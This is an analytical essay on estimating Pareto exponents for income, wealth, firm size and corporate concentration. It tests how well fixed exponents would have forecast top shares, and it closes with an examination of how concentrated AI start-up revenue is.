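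The 61% figure for capital income is much less certain than the ranking. Tax records cover the richest households far better than this survey does, and Gaillard and colleagues use them to estimate an α of 1.28 for capital income including capital gains. With that α, the same formula gives the top 1% a share of 37%. Even so, capital income is far more concentrated than labour income in every source. If the returns from AI reach households mainly as dividends and capital gains, an exponent fitted to wages or total income will understate how concentrated those returns are.

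Similar gaps appear outside the United States. Hu estimated consumption and wealth tails for eight countries, using the top tenth of each distribution. The data come from recent waves of an Australian survey and a euro-area survey, and from a 2018 Chinese survey.

| Country | α, consumption | α, wealth | Passed Hu's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.17 | 2.12 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 2.91 | 2.10 | Yes |
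| Finland | 4.69 | 1.86 | No |
| France | 2.74 | 1.73 | No |
| Spain | 3.08 | 1.66 | No |
| Italy | 3.38 | 1.62 | Yes |
| China | 2.81 | 1.61 (without housing) | Not tested |
| Germany | 4.09 | 1.60 | Yes |

Hu set the checks in advance, covering how the survey measured each quantity, how well the Pareto tail fitted, whether α was stable when the threshold moved, and whether the standard errors were reliable. Among the four countries that passed, Australia, Germany and Italy had a statistically significant gap between the two exponents. Only Germany and Italy passed a stricter check for calculations that assume an exact Pareto distribution.

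The Australian figure needed a correction because the public data cap fortunes at A$8 million. Hu had access to a restricted version without the cap, which gave wealth exponents within about 0.07 of the corrected ones.

These gaps create a problem for standard economic models that Hu calls the "Pareto trap". In many models, rich households always consume at least a fixed fraction of their wealth, so anyone with an enormous fortune also consumes an enormous amount. The consumption tail then can't be thinner than the wealth tail, but in the surveys it is. A correct forecast of how AI changes the wealth tail would therefore not be a forecast of how unequal spending will be.

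The wealth exponents in the table are not directly comparable with American estimates for the top 1%. Wildauer and Heck's strict α for 2019 is 1.46 from the 91st percentile and 1.75 from the 99th, a larger difference than that between Germany and France. Other studies they review used different groups. Jagielski and colleagues (2017) estimated 1.5, plus or minus 0.3, from the tax records of the 100 richest Norwegians in 2010–2013. Jayadev (2008) found values of around 2 in Indian wealth surveys from 1991 and 2002.

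### Billionaires

Imberg and Shaban (2026), in *Billionaire Census 2026*, counted 3,795 billionaires in 2025, with a combined $15.1 trillion. The data come from Altrata, a company that sells information about wealthy people. Dividing the log of the ratio between two counts by the log of the ratio between their thresholds gives a rough α for each range of wealth:

| Range | People above the lower limit | α within the range |
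|---|---|---|
| $5 million to $30 million | 5.9 million | 1.32 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | 557,000 | 1.42 |
| $1 billion to $2 billion | 3,795 | 0.89 |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | 2,042 | 1.16 |
| $5 billion to $10 billion | 703 | 1.34 |
| $10 billion to $50 billion | 278 | 1.40 |

Among billionaires, α rises steadily with wealth, which means the tail gets thinner. Teulings and Toussaint found a similar thinning in the Forbes lists. Extrapolating from the α measured between $1 billion and $2 billion would predict 115 people above $50 billion, but there were 29. The sudden drop in α from 1.42 to 0.89 at $1 billion looks suspicious, however. Altrata may miss many people with just over $1 billion, or it may estimate the number of smaller fortunes differently.

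*Top-End Wealth Accumulation* (Remington, 2023) also found low exponents for billionaires on the 2021 Forbes list, between 0.83 and 0.97 in the United States, China, Germany, India and Russia. These estimates come from plain rank regressions, so they may be somewhat too low. Remington also found that α for the world's 100 richest people had fallen below 1.5 over the previous decade.

Imberg and Shaban report that the 29 people with more than $50 billion each held 27% of all billionaire wealth in 2025, while people above that threshold held 7% in 2017. But the size of the group changes, because the threshold is fixed and inflation and rising share prices push more people over it.

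| Year | Billionaires | People above $50 billion | Their share of billionaire wealth | α between $1 billion and $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,754 | 10 | 7.2% | 1.44 |
| 2019 | 2,825 | 15 | 11.4% | 1.34 |
| 2021 | 3,311 | 20 | 17.4% | 1.31 |
| 2023 | 3,323 | 18 | 16.3% | 1.33 |
| 2025 | 3,795 | 29 | 27.2% | 1.25 |

A fairer comparison uses the same fraction of billionaires in both years, which means comparing ten people out of 2,754 with about 14 out of 3,795. In 2025, the richest 14 would hold 13% of billionaire wealth if all 29 people had equal fortunes, and 22% if the other 15 had just over $50 billion each. So the share of this top group roughly doubled or tripled, while the published figure nearly quadrupled.

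That is still a large change in eight years. If a forecaster in 2017 had known how many billionaires there would be in 2025, but had assumed that the share of them with more than $50 billion would stay the same, they would have predicted 14 such people, about half the actual number.

Concentration changed little lower in the tail. Billionaires' share of the wealth held by people with more than $30 million has stayed between 23% and 25% since the mid-2010s. An exponent fitted to that whole group would probably have hidden much of what happened at the very top.

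AI probably contributed to the rise. Imberg and Shaban looked at the 150 listed companies that account for the most billionaire wealth. Over 2024 and 2025, those that made meaningful investments in AI outperformed the others by 23% in market value growth. Shaban warns in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) against treating this figure as precise, since some billionaires built AI companies and others only used AI to cut costs. The comparison also can't show how the same companies would have performed without AI.

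Broader groups at the top have also gained. The richest 0.001% of people in the world, about 56,000 people, have nearly doubled their share of global wealth since 1995, according to World Inequality Report figures in Fortune (2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) notes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* that the richest 0.1% of US households hold 15% of the country's wealth. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, which leaves out the Forbes 400, the top 0.1%'s share rose from 10% in 1989 to 14% in 2019.

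### What a fixed exponent would have forecast

*Efficient Minimum Distance Estimation of Pareto Exponent from Top Income Shares* (2019), using income shares that include capital gains, finds that the exponent for American incomes fell sharply between about 1975 and 1985 and has stayed near 1.5 since. To illustrate with rounded values, suppose η rose from 0.54 in 1980 to 0.69 more recently, so that α fell from 1.85 to 1.45. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, the top 1% share would have risen from 12% to 24%. A forecaster in 1980, midway through the fall, who held the exponent fixed would have predicted only half of the later share.

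The size of the error depends heavily on the date and the kind of income. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* (2022) reports that α for capital income was about 1.2 before 1940, reached 2.0 in the 1960s and returned to 1.2 after 1985. Gaillard and colleagues find that α for American wealth fell from 1.55 in 1980 to between 1.25 and 1.4 in 2020. The next table gives the top shares from the same formula for these series and for Atkinson's estimates for Britain.

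| Series | Exponent held fixed | Later exponent | Forecast top 1% share | Share with the later exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income, 1980 to recent years (illustrative) | 1.85 | 1.45 | 12% | 24% |
| US income, 1985 to 2019 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| US capital income, 1970 to after 1985 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 10% | 46% |
| US wealth, 1980 to 2020 | 1.55 | 1.25 to 1.4 | 20% | 27% to 40% |
| British income, 1919 to 1979 | 1.46 | 2.96 | 23% | 4.7% |

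The worst underestimate is for capital income, which would also matter most if AI replaced a lot of paid work. The British forecast overestimates concentration, because incomes became much less concentrated. Neither error came from a long, gradual trend that a forecaster could easily have extended. The exponent for American capital income changed and then returned to its earlier value, and British incomes have since become more concentrated again.

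The second row looks like a success only for the exponent. The national top 1% share kept rising after 1985 even though α barely moved. *Efficient Minimum Distance Estimation* and *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents* both explain that the rich pulled away from everyone else, but inequality among the rich did not increase. A forecaster who predicted α correctly but assumed that the tail's share of all income would stay the same would have missed the rise.

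The Survey of Consumer Finances shows something similar for wealth. Wildauer and Heck's strict α for the top 1% barely changed, from 1.72 in 1989 to 1.75 in 2019, yet the top 1%'s share of the wealth in the survey rose from 30% to 37%. About two-thirds of that increase came from growth in the top 9%'s share, from 65% to 75%, and the rest came from the top 1% holding more of that group's wealth. Gaillard and colleagues instead report a fall in the wealth exponent, so even the direction of the drift depends on the data and method.

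Studies also disagree about incomes between 1985 and 2000. *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution in the USA in 1983-2018* (2021) fits an exponential curve to most incomes and a Pareto tail to the highest, and lets the boundary between them move. It finds that α fell significantly from 1983 to 2000, then stayed roughly constant overall, though it dipped during financial bubbles and rose during crashes. An exponent fitted during an AI boom could therefore be temporarily low, particularly if the income data include capital gains.

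Short-term noise can be as large as the historical changes. Wildauer and Heck's strict α for the incomes of the top 1% rose from 1.45 in the 1989 survey to 1.95 in the 1992 survey. Under a full Pareto distribution, these exponents correspond to top 1% shares of 24% and 11%, so a forecast based on a single survey could have used either figure.

Economists disagree about how much American inequality has risen. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate the distribution of all national income, including income that does not appear on tax returns, and find a large increase in the top 1% share since 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter also start from tax data but find a much smaller increase before tax, and little change since the 1960s after taxes and government transfers. One major difference is that Piketty, Saez and Zucman assign much more unreported business income to the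 top. If Auten and Splinter are right, a 1980 forecast that kept top shares fixed was much less wrong than the Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimates suggest. How economists allocate missing income can also affect α, because the exponent depends on how that income is divided within the tail.

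## Company data: the tails of firm size, sales and investor gains

Company records avoid some of the problems of household surveys because census and tax offices count nearly every firm, including the largest. The Pareto exponent α for firms seems to be about 1, but more exact estimates vary by threshold, industry and period. These differences matter for forecasting because top shares are very sensitive to α when it is near 1.

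### Zipf's law in American firm sizes

*U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) provides much of the evidence for Zipf's law in firm sizes. Earlier researchers had found a lognormal distribution, but they used Compustat, a database of listed companies, which are a poor sample of all firms. Companies in Compustat averaged 4,605 employees in 1997, and the database had only about a quarter as many firms with 500 or more employees as the official count.

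Axtell instead obtained Census Bureau counts of all 4.8 million American firms with at least one employee, grouped into size classes, each starting at about three times the size of the one before. On logarithmic axes, the counts lay close to a line with a slope of −1.008 (standard error 0.040). Adding 15.5 million businesses without employees changed the slope to −0.963, and measuring size by revenue gave −1.039.

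This regression gives the same weight to a class of six giant firms as to a class of a million tiny ones. Axtell's counts also allow a direct calculation of α between one size and another:

| Employees | Firms at or above the lower limit | α within the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4,821,940 | 0.49 |
| 5 to 41 | 2,183,870 | 1.00 |
| 41 to 365 | 266,060 | 1.13 |
| 365 to 3,281 | 22,311 | 1.00 |
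| 3,281 to 29,525 | 2,499 | 1.08 |
| 29,525 to 265,721 | 232 | 1.66 |

For firms with 5 to about 30,000 employees, α stays between 1.00 and 1.13. Above that size, the tail is much thinner.

### The share of the largest firm

Under an exact Zipf ranking, the sizes of N firms add up to about ln N + 0.58 times the size of the largest. The largest firm's share of the total is therefore

1/(ln N + 0.58)

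With 4.8 million firms, the predicted share of the largest firm is 6.3%. But Axtell's counts show that no American firm had more than 797,161 employees in 1997. Total employment was at least 66.7 million, the total if every firm were at the bottom of its size class. The largest firm's share was therefore below 1.2%, less than a fifth of the prediction.

Zipf's law still overstates the size of the largest firm. With six million firms, it implies that the largest has 6.2% of all jobs. Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, has about 1.6 million workers there, a little over 1% of private-sector jobs.

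Chance is a poor explanation for the absence of firms with more than 797,161 employees in 1997. That year, 2,499 firms had at least 3,281 employees. If Zipf's law had held from that size up, about ten of them should have had more than 797,161, and the probability of there being none would have been about 1 in 30,000. An α of 1.06 would still predict seven such firms. Something limits the size of the very largest employers, but a forecaster can't tell from the exponent what it is or whether it would also limit a company that needs few employees.

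### Tests on confidential census records

Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, tested Zipf's law on the confidential records behind such tables. Their data cover nearly every non-farm private firm with at least one employee in five census years between 1982 and 2012. They fitted four distributions by maximum likelihood:

- a Pareto distribution
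- a lognormal
- a mixture, in which some firms come from a lognormal and the others from a Pareto distribution
- a product, in which each firm's size is a lognormal number multiplied by a Pareto number

The product would make sense if a firm's size depended on two separate things, such as its productivity and the demand for what it sells.

They began by repeating Axtell's method on their own data. It gave an α of 1.057, almost the same as the 1.059 in Axtell's published results, so any disagreement had to come from the methods. When they fitted a Pareto distribution to all firms by maximum likelihood, α was only about 0.6 in every year. That estimate mostly reflects the huge number of very small firms. For 1997 they also raised the threshold step by step and tested whether a Pareto tail or a lognormal made the data more probable:

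| Minimum employees | Firms | α | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,750,000 | 0.76 | Lognormal |
| 10 | 1,160,000 | 1.05 | Lognormal |
| 50 | 210,000 | 1.12 | Pareto |
| 200 | 43,000 | 1.05 | Pareto |
| 1,000 | 8,100 | 1.01 | Lognormal |
| 5,000 | 1,600 | 1.11 | Lognormal |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.23 | Lognormal |

The Pareto tail fit better than the lognormal only at thresholds from 25 to 200 employees. The test was inconclusive at 300, and the lognormal fit better at every tested threshold from 400 up.

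The lognormal fits the upper tail better than a Pareto distribution does, but the difference between them is small. On logarithmic axes, the lognormal fitted to firms with 400 or more employees is almost straight, as a Pareto would be. Its slope corresponds to an α of 0.97 at 400 employees, 1.07 at 10,000 and 1.20 at a million. With 20,000 firms, a test can detect a bend this slight.

Across all firms, the mixture fitted best in every year and the product came second. Kondo and colleagues then checked how well each fitted distribution reproduced the share of employment in firms of different sizes, which is more relevant to forecasting concentration. The next table groups their results for 1997, and its Pareto column uses Axtell's exponent.

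| Employees | Actual share of jobs | Pareto, α = 1.06 | Lognormal | Mixture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 20% | 22% | 26% | 2% | 23% |
| 20 to 499 | 32% | 23% | 62% | 3% | 42% |
| 500 to 9,999 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 2% | 20% |
| 10,000 or more | 25% | 37% | 0.2% | 93% | 16% |

The lognormal fits the number of firms of each size better than the Pareto distribution does, but it predicts almost none of the jobs at the largest firms. The mixture predicts far too many, because its Pareto part has an α of 0.74 and a simulation therefore produces a few impossibly large firms that employ nearly everyone. A distribution can evidently fit best in a statistical test on millions of firms and still be useless for forecasting concentration, because the test gives every firm equal weight, while concentration depends on a few hundred of them.

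The product fits best overall, though it understates the largest firms. Its Pareto part had an α between 1.22 and 1.26 in all five years. The product's tail should approach this exponent at very large sizes, where the lognormal part no longer affects the slope. In *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), the published version of the work, Kondo, Lewis and Stella again prefer a lognormal combined with a Pareto distribution whose exponent is not 1.

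If they are right, forecasts based on Zipf's law are too high. In a strict Pareto tail, the top 1% of firms have 77% of the total when α is 1.06, but 40% when it is 1.25. But the American result may not apply everywhere. *Re-examination of the size distribution of firms* finds that the sales of Japanese companies have a longer upper tail than a lognormal distribution.

### Differences between industries

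A single exponent for all firms in a country does not show the large differences between industries. *Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (Watanabe, 2026) is mainly a study of ancient Japanese burial mounds, but it compares them with the 2005 sales of about 700,000 Japanese companies. The sales tail is close to a line with α = 1 in many manufacturing, wholesale and retail industries, but closer to one with α = 0.5 in electricity, gas and water, and in finance and insurance.

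Watanabe suggests that regulation explains the difference. Where entry is hard and the state protects existing firms, large firms rarely fail or lose their position, so they have longer to grow. The evidence is suggestive at best. Watanabe compared the curves with guide lines by eye and did not estimate the exponents, and protected industries also differ in ways unrelated to regulation. Electricity and water networks, for example, are expensive to duplicate.

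An older study of company profits fits the explanation less well. Mizuno, Katori and colleagues, in *Statistical Laws in the Income of Japanese Companies*, used the pre-tax incomes that large companies reported to the tax authorities:

| Industry | α for company income |
|---|---|
| Electrical products | 0.78 |
| Groceries | 0.87 |
| Land transport | 0.92 |
| Building | 1.12 |
| Real estate brokers | 1.25 |
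| Banks | No power law |

Electrical products, an industry that competed worldwide, has the heaviest tail in this table. Banks do not follow a power law, and Mizuno and colleagues think this may be because the government had a policy of saving them from bankruptcy. Protection may therefore change the shape of the tail without reliably lowering α.

Industries with low exponents should also eventually dominate the national tail. If electricity sales had an α of 0.5 at all sizes and other industries had an α of 1, nearly every firm above some size would be an electricity company, and the national α would be 0.5 too. The national exponent stays near 1, so the heavier tails must either end within the range of existing firms or not yet matter there. An exponent from a single industry can be correct for its existing firms and still give absurd results for slightly larger ones. A forecaster who fits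 an exponent to AI companies alone would face the same problem.

### Zipf's law among young firms

Most models of firm growth imply that a Pareto tail takes a long time to form. A firm that grows 20% a year takes 38 years to become a thousand times larger. In these models the largest firms are therefore mainly old, and an industry only a few years old should not yet have a stable tail.

Arata, Yoshikawa and Okamoto (2025), in *Explaining Zipf's Law by Rapid Growth*, found the opposite in Japan. Their paper, from the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), uses the sales of more than a million firms from 2010 to 2020. Firms less than 50 years old had a Pareto tail with an α near 1, while firms more than 70 years old were closer to a lognormal. The younger group covers a wide range of ages, but the tail also appeared, with a similar slope, in each five-year age group within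 it. The proportion of young firms did not fall as sales rose, and in some age groups it increased.

They attribute this to how firms grow. Annual growth rates also have heavy tails, meaning that a few firms expand enormously in a single year. A giant firm has therefore most likely had one extraordinary year rather than a long run of good ones. To test this, they took firms with very high growth over several years and removed each firm's best year. The remaining years looked like those of ordinary firms, whereas firms that were consistently better should have shown above-average growth in those years too. Mergers could produce such jumps, but in a companion study the jumps remained important after they excluded mergers.

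The tail therefore need not take decades to form, which removes one objection to using exponents for a young industry. But in Arata and colleagues' explanation, α depends on how often firms make very large jumps and on how unequal they are when they start, and both could be different for AI companies. The growth rates also have a Weibull tail rather than a Pareto one, so even this explanation does not guarantee the same α for firms much larger than today's.

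### Investors' gains

Shareholders in a huge company can lose money if they paid too much for their shares, so measuring investors' gains requires separate data.

In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) took every company with common stock on the main American exchanges since 1926 and calculated how much more its shareholders gained, in dollars, than they would have from Treasury bills (short-term government debt). The net gain was nearly $35 trillion. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of it, and the rest together only matched Treasury bills. Ninety companies, about a third of 1%, accounted for half. In *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019*, Bessembinder extended the calculation to 26,168 companies and found a net gain of $47.4 trillion. About 58% of the companies reduced their shareholders' wealth, and five companies produced 22%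 of the net gain from 2017 to 2019.

The top-share formula is not suited to converting these figures into an exponent, because it assumes that no unit has a negative value, and here some companies' losses cancel others' gains. The best companies' share of the net gain can therefore reach or exceed 100% while many other companies also make money. If we applied the formula anyway, it would give an α of about 1.14 for the 90 companies with half of the net gain and exactly 1 for the 4% with all of it.

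The concentration of gains also depends on how long investors hold their shares. As random returns compound, final values become more unequal every year. A count that covers nine decades is therefore a poor guide to how unequally investors will gain from AI over the next five or ten years.

Returns on venture capital, which finances young private companies, give a more direct estimate. The venture capital firm Correlation Ventures collected the results of 21,640 American financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than the investors had put in. About 4% returned at least ten times the investment, 1.5% at least twenty times and 0.4% at least fifty times. These proportions imply an α of about 1.4 both between ten and twenty times and between twenty and fifty times. Rounding alone means the second estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6, because the reported 0.4% could be any proportion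 between 0.35% and 0.45%.

Even that range allows widely different profits. With an α of 1.4, the financings that returned at least ten times the investment would return 35 times on average. If all financings were the same size, this 4% alone would pay back 1.4 times the money invested in all of them. With an α of 1.2, it would pay back 2.4 times. These figures are returns per dollar invested. The distribution of dollar gains also depends on how much money went into each company, and a large late investment at a high price may return far less per dollar than a small early one.

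### A century of corporate concentration

American tax records let us test a company exponent as a forecast. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised a century of tables in which the tax authorities counted corporations by size. For each year they estimated the shares of the largest corporations, without assuming a single α for the whole distribution. The top 1% by receipts (roughly, sales) had 60% of all corporate receipts in 1959 and 80% in 2018. Assets became even more concentrated. The table shows each share with the α it would imply under an exact Pareto law.

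| Share | First year | Implied α | 2018 | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of receipts (from 1959) | 60% | 1.12 | 80% | 1.05 |
| Top 1% of assets (from 1931) | 70% | 1.08 | 97% | 1.01 |
| Top 0.1% of assets (from 1931) | 47% | 1.12 | 88% | 1.02 |
| Top 0.1%'s part of the top 1%'s assets (from 1931) | 67% | 1.21 | 91% | 1.04 |

A forecaster in 1959 who knew the implied α for receipts exactly and held it fixed would have predicted that in 2018 the top 1% of corporations would take 60% of receipts and the other 99% would take 40%, twice their actual share. Yet α fell by only 0.07. This is about two standard errors of a Hill estimate from 1,000 firms, so a forecaster with a sample of that size could barely have detected the change even afterwards.

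This helps explain how researchers can call the exponent stable while concentration rises. Mizuno and colleagues report that the incomes of the 1,000 largest Japanese companies followed Zipf's law for 30 years, and their graphs show parallel lines with slopes close to −1. But exponents of 1.12 and 1.05 look nearly the same on such a graph.

The implied α also depends on which share one uses. The three rows for 1931 assets give 1.08, 1.12 and 1.21 for the same corporations, so the distribution was not exactly Pareto. The last row is probably the best guide to the tail, because small corporations don't affect it.

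Small corporations matter because the number of corporations in the United States grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010. Under an exact Zipf ranking, this growth alone would raise the share of the top 1% from 66% to 71%. The actual rise in the asset share was far larger, and the rise within the top 1% confirms that the largest corporations pulled away from other large ones. Changes to the rules on when related companies could file a joint tax return also affect the figures, but Kwon and colleagues find rising concentration under each set of rules.

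Would it have been better to extend the trend? For the whole economy, yes. The top 1%'s share of corporate net income rose from 60% in 1918 to 79% in 1974, and its share of receipts later rose at about the same pace. But the trend was much less steady within industries. These are the average asset shares of the top 1% of corporations in each sector:

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
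|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 36% | 31% | 41% | 47% |

A forecaster in the 1950s would have seen no trend in concentration in services and a slight fall in trade. Both sectors then became far more concentrated, while agriculture changed much less. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) find that concentration rose most in industries that were investing more heavily in research and information technology. They take this as evidence of growing economies of scale, since a large firm can spread the cost of software or research over more sales. A forecaster who expects AI to have similar economies of scale therefore has reason to expect α to fall, but the historical series doesn't show by how much.

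Concentration has also risen in other rich countries. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2024) reports that the top 1% of German firms had about 40% of sales in the 1920s, 60% by the 1970s and 70% by the 2010s. In Australia, the top 1% of corporations increased their share of net income from about 40% in the 1940s to 80% in 2000, but the share has been roughly flat since. Extending the Australian trend for another two decades would have overestimated concentration.

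Employment did not become more concentrated along with sales. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) summarises a later version of the study, which covers ten countries. In most of them, the top 1% of firms by employment had roughly half of all jobs throughout the twentieth century, which corresponds to an α of about 1.18. The share of sales made by the top 1% of firms by sales rose from about half in the 1950s and 1960s to 70–80% by the 2010s, so the implied α fell to 1.05–1.08. The researchers suggest that automation may explain the difference, because large firms increasingly used machines in place of workers.

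Whether the exponent looks stable therefore depends on how firm size is measured. Much of the evidence for a constant firm-size distribution, including the data Jones used, is based on employment. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the distribution of assets or output does not appear stationary. The returns from AI will come as sales and profits, and AI may let firms expand without hiring, so a forecaster should not rely on the stability of the employment exponent.

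Rising concentration among companies also does not necessarily mean rising concentration among households. Between the 1920s and the 1970s, the top 1% of American corporations increased their share of corporate assets, while the top 1% of households' shares of income and wealth fell. Someone who correctly predicted the corporate exponent and assumed households would follow would have wrongly predicted rising household concentration.

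## Early data on AI: revenue, customers and funding

AI companies have had large sales for only about three years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Anyone fitting a Pareto exponent to AI itself has to rely on journalists' counts, investor research, payment records and the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before listing its shares.

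The most convenient sample is a May 2026 count of 34 start-ups that sell AI models or applications based on them, published in the technology news site The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Together they had nearly $80 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 89% of it, and Anthropic alone had about half, as MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports. That leaves about 39% for OpenAI and 11%, or $8.8 billion, for the other 32 firms.

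Six months earlier, the same 34 firms had about $38 billion in revenue, and the two leaders had 84.5% of it. The leaders' revenue therefore grew by about 120% over those six months, and the other 32 firms' revenue by about 50%.

### One exponent for 34 firms

The simplest fit is a rank-size law, in which the firm at rank r has revenue proportional to r^(−1/α). The share of the top two of 34 firms is then

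(1 + 2^(−1/α)) ÷ (1 + 2^(−1/α) + 3^(−1/α) + … + 34^(−1/α))

Setting this to 89% gives an α of about 0.39. The table compares the revenues this law predicts with the reported revenues. The figure for Cursor, a coding tool, comes from Ramp (2026), which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses.

| Rank | Predicted with α = 0.39 | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61 billion | about $40 billion (Anthropic) |
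| 2 | $10 billion | about $31 billion (OpenAI) |
| 3 | $3.6 billion | about $2 billion (Cursor) |
| 4 to 6 | $1.7 billion, $1.0 billion and $0.6 billion | over $0.5 billion each (Cognition, ElevenLabs and Perplexity) |
| 7 to 34 | $1.9 billion in total | up to about $5 billion in total |

The law gets the combined share of the top two right because we chose α to match it. But it predicts that the leader's revenue would be almost six times the runner-up's, when Anthropic's was only about 1.3 times OpenAI's. Choosing α to match that ratio instead gives α = 2.7, but then the top two would have only 13% of the revenue.

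No value of α fits both the 1.3-fold gap between the first and second of these firms and the gap of about 15-fold between the second and third. In a rank-size law, those ratios are 2^(1/α) and 1.5^(1/α), so the largest relative gap is always between first and second.

This pattern could be chance, since samples from a Pareto tail scatter around the rank-size law. With α = 0.39, the top two would be at least this close in about 9% of samples, and the second would be at least 15 times the third in about 12%. These two gaps are independent in a Pareto tail, so both would occur in about 1% of samples. That is fairly strong evidence against a single tail, though somewhat weaker than the 1% figure implies, because we chose the test after seeing the data.

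If we rank the other 32 firms separately, with Cursor first at $2 billion and a total of $8.8 billion, α is about 1.05. The next four firms would then have about $1.0 billion, $0.7 billion, $0.54 billion and $0.43 billion. Four firms, including Cursor, would be above $500 million, the same number that MediaPost names. This very loose check suggests that the smaller AI firms may be distributed much like firms in general, and that the two largest don't belong to the same tail.

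The likely reason is that the largest companies are in a different business. Anthropic and OpenAI spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power to train and run their own models, while many of the others sell applications that run on other companies' models. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes several layers of the AI industry, from specialised chips to access to the leading models, as much closer to oligopoly than to perfect competition. The paper's benchmark is a standard oligopoly model in which firms with the same costs all end up the same size, so it doesn't produce a Pareto tail. Concentration in that model depends on how many firms can afford to compete, which the Pareto exponent doesn't measure.

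With the fitted α of 0.39, adding lower-ranked firms would also barely change the leaders' share. Revenue falls so quickly with rank that the top two would keep about 89% of the total whether there were 34 firms or infinitely many.

### What counts as AI revenue

The 89% figure depends heavily on which firms are in the sample. The Information left out listed companies, as well as start-ups that rent out AI servers. MediaPost notes that Microsoft had made at least $6 billion from its Copilot applications, and that Google sells its Gemini models and uses AI in its search engine, where it helps to sell advertising. Google would be hard to add properly because much of its return from AI comes as advertising revenue, some of which it might have earned without AI.

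The list also omits Chinese firms. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined. If that ratio held in May, including these firms would lower the top two's share from 89% to about 82%.

Widening the market's boundary makes a bigger difference. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic and OpenAI at a combined $105 billion by August, and cite an estimate from the research group Exponential View that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. On those figures, the two companies had about 53% of the market. Matching that share would take an α of 0.74 with 34 firms in the market, or 0.67 with 1,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, warns that concentration figures depend on where the analyst draws the market's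 boundary, and that a high figure need not mean competition is weak.

Exponential View's total also removes double counting, which The Information's does not appear to do. When a programmer pays Cursor and Cursor pays Anthropic to use its model, the same dollar can appear in both companies' revenue. Counting it twice makes the market look larger. It can also make the market look less concentrated, because the list includes all of Cursor's revenue even though Cursor passes part of it on to the leading companies.

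The two leaders also record cloud sales differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives from the platform. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. If we assume that the platforms keep 20% of those sales, Anthropic's $40 billion in May becomes $36 billion on OpenAI's basis. This accounting change alone raises the α implied by the ratio of the two leaders' revenues from 2.7 to 4.6.

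Finally, when a company is growing this fast, its revenue figure depends heavily on the period used. Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $68 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time was about $50 billion, so comparing that with Anthropic's revenue for the past 12 months would wrongly rank OpenAI first.

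### How quickly the figures change

The next table tracks the two leaders. The figures for the first two dates and August come from You and Bye, and those for May come from The Information's count. The last row uses Sacra's October estimate for Anthropic and the November figure for OpenAI from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Leader ÷ runner-up | α implied by that ratio |
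|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 5.5 | 0.41 |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | 2.3 | 0.82 |
| May 2026 | $40 billion | $31 billion | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| October–November 2026 | $80 billion | $50 billion | 1.6 | 1.5 |

An estimate of α from two firms is almost worthless statistically. In the table, the implied α more than tripled in about five months as Anthropic went from less than half of OpenAI's size to well ahead of it.

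A forecast of concentration can still be accurate if the leader changes. The combined share of the top two was fairly predictable over this short period. A forecaster who fitted α in late 2025 would have got 0.43 and predicted that the top two would still have 84.5% of the start-ups' revenue in May, not far from the actual 89%. The same fit would have predicted a leader nearly five times the size of the runner-up, but it would not have helped an investor choose between the two companies.

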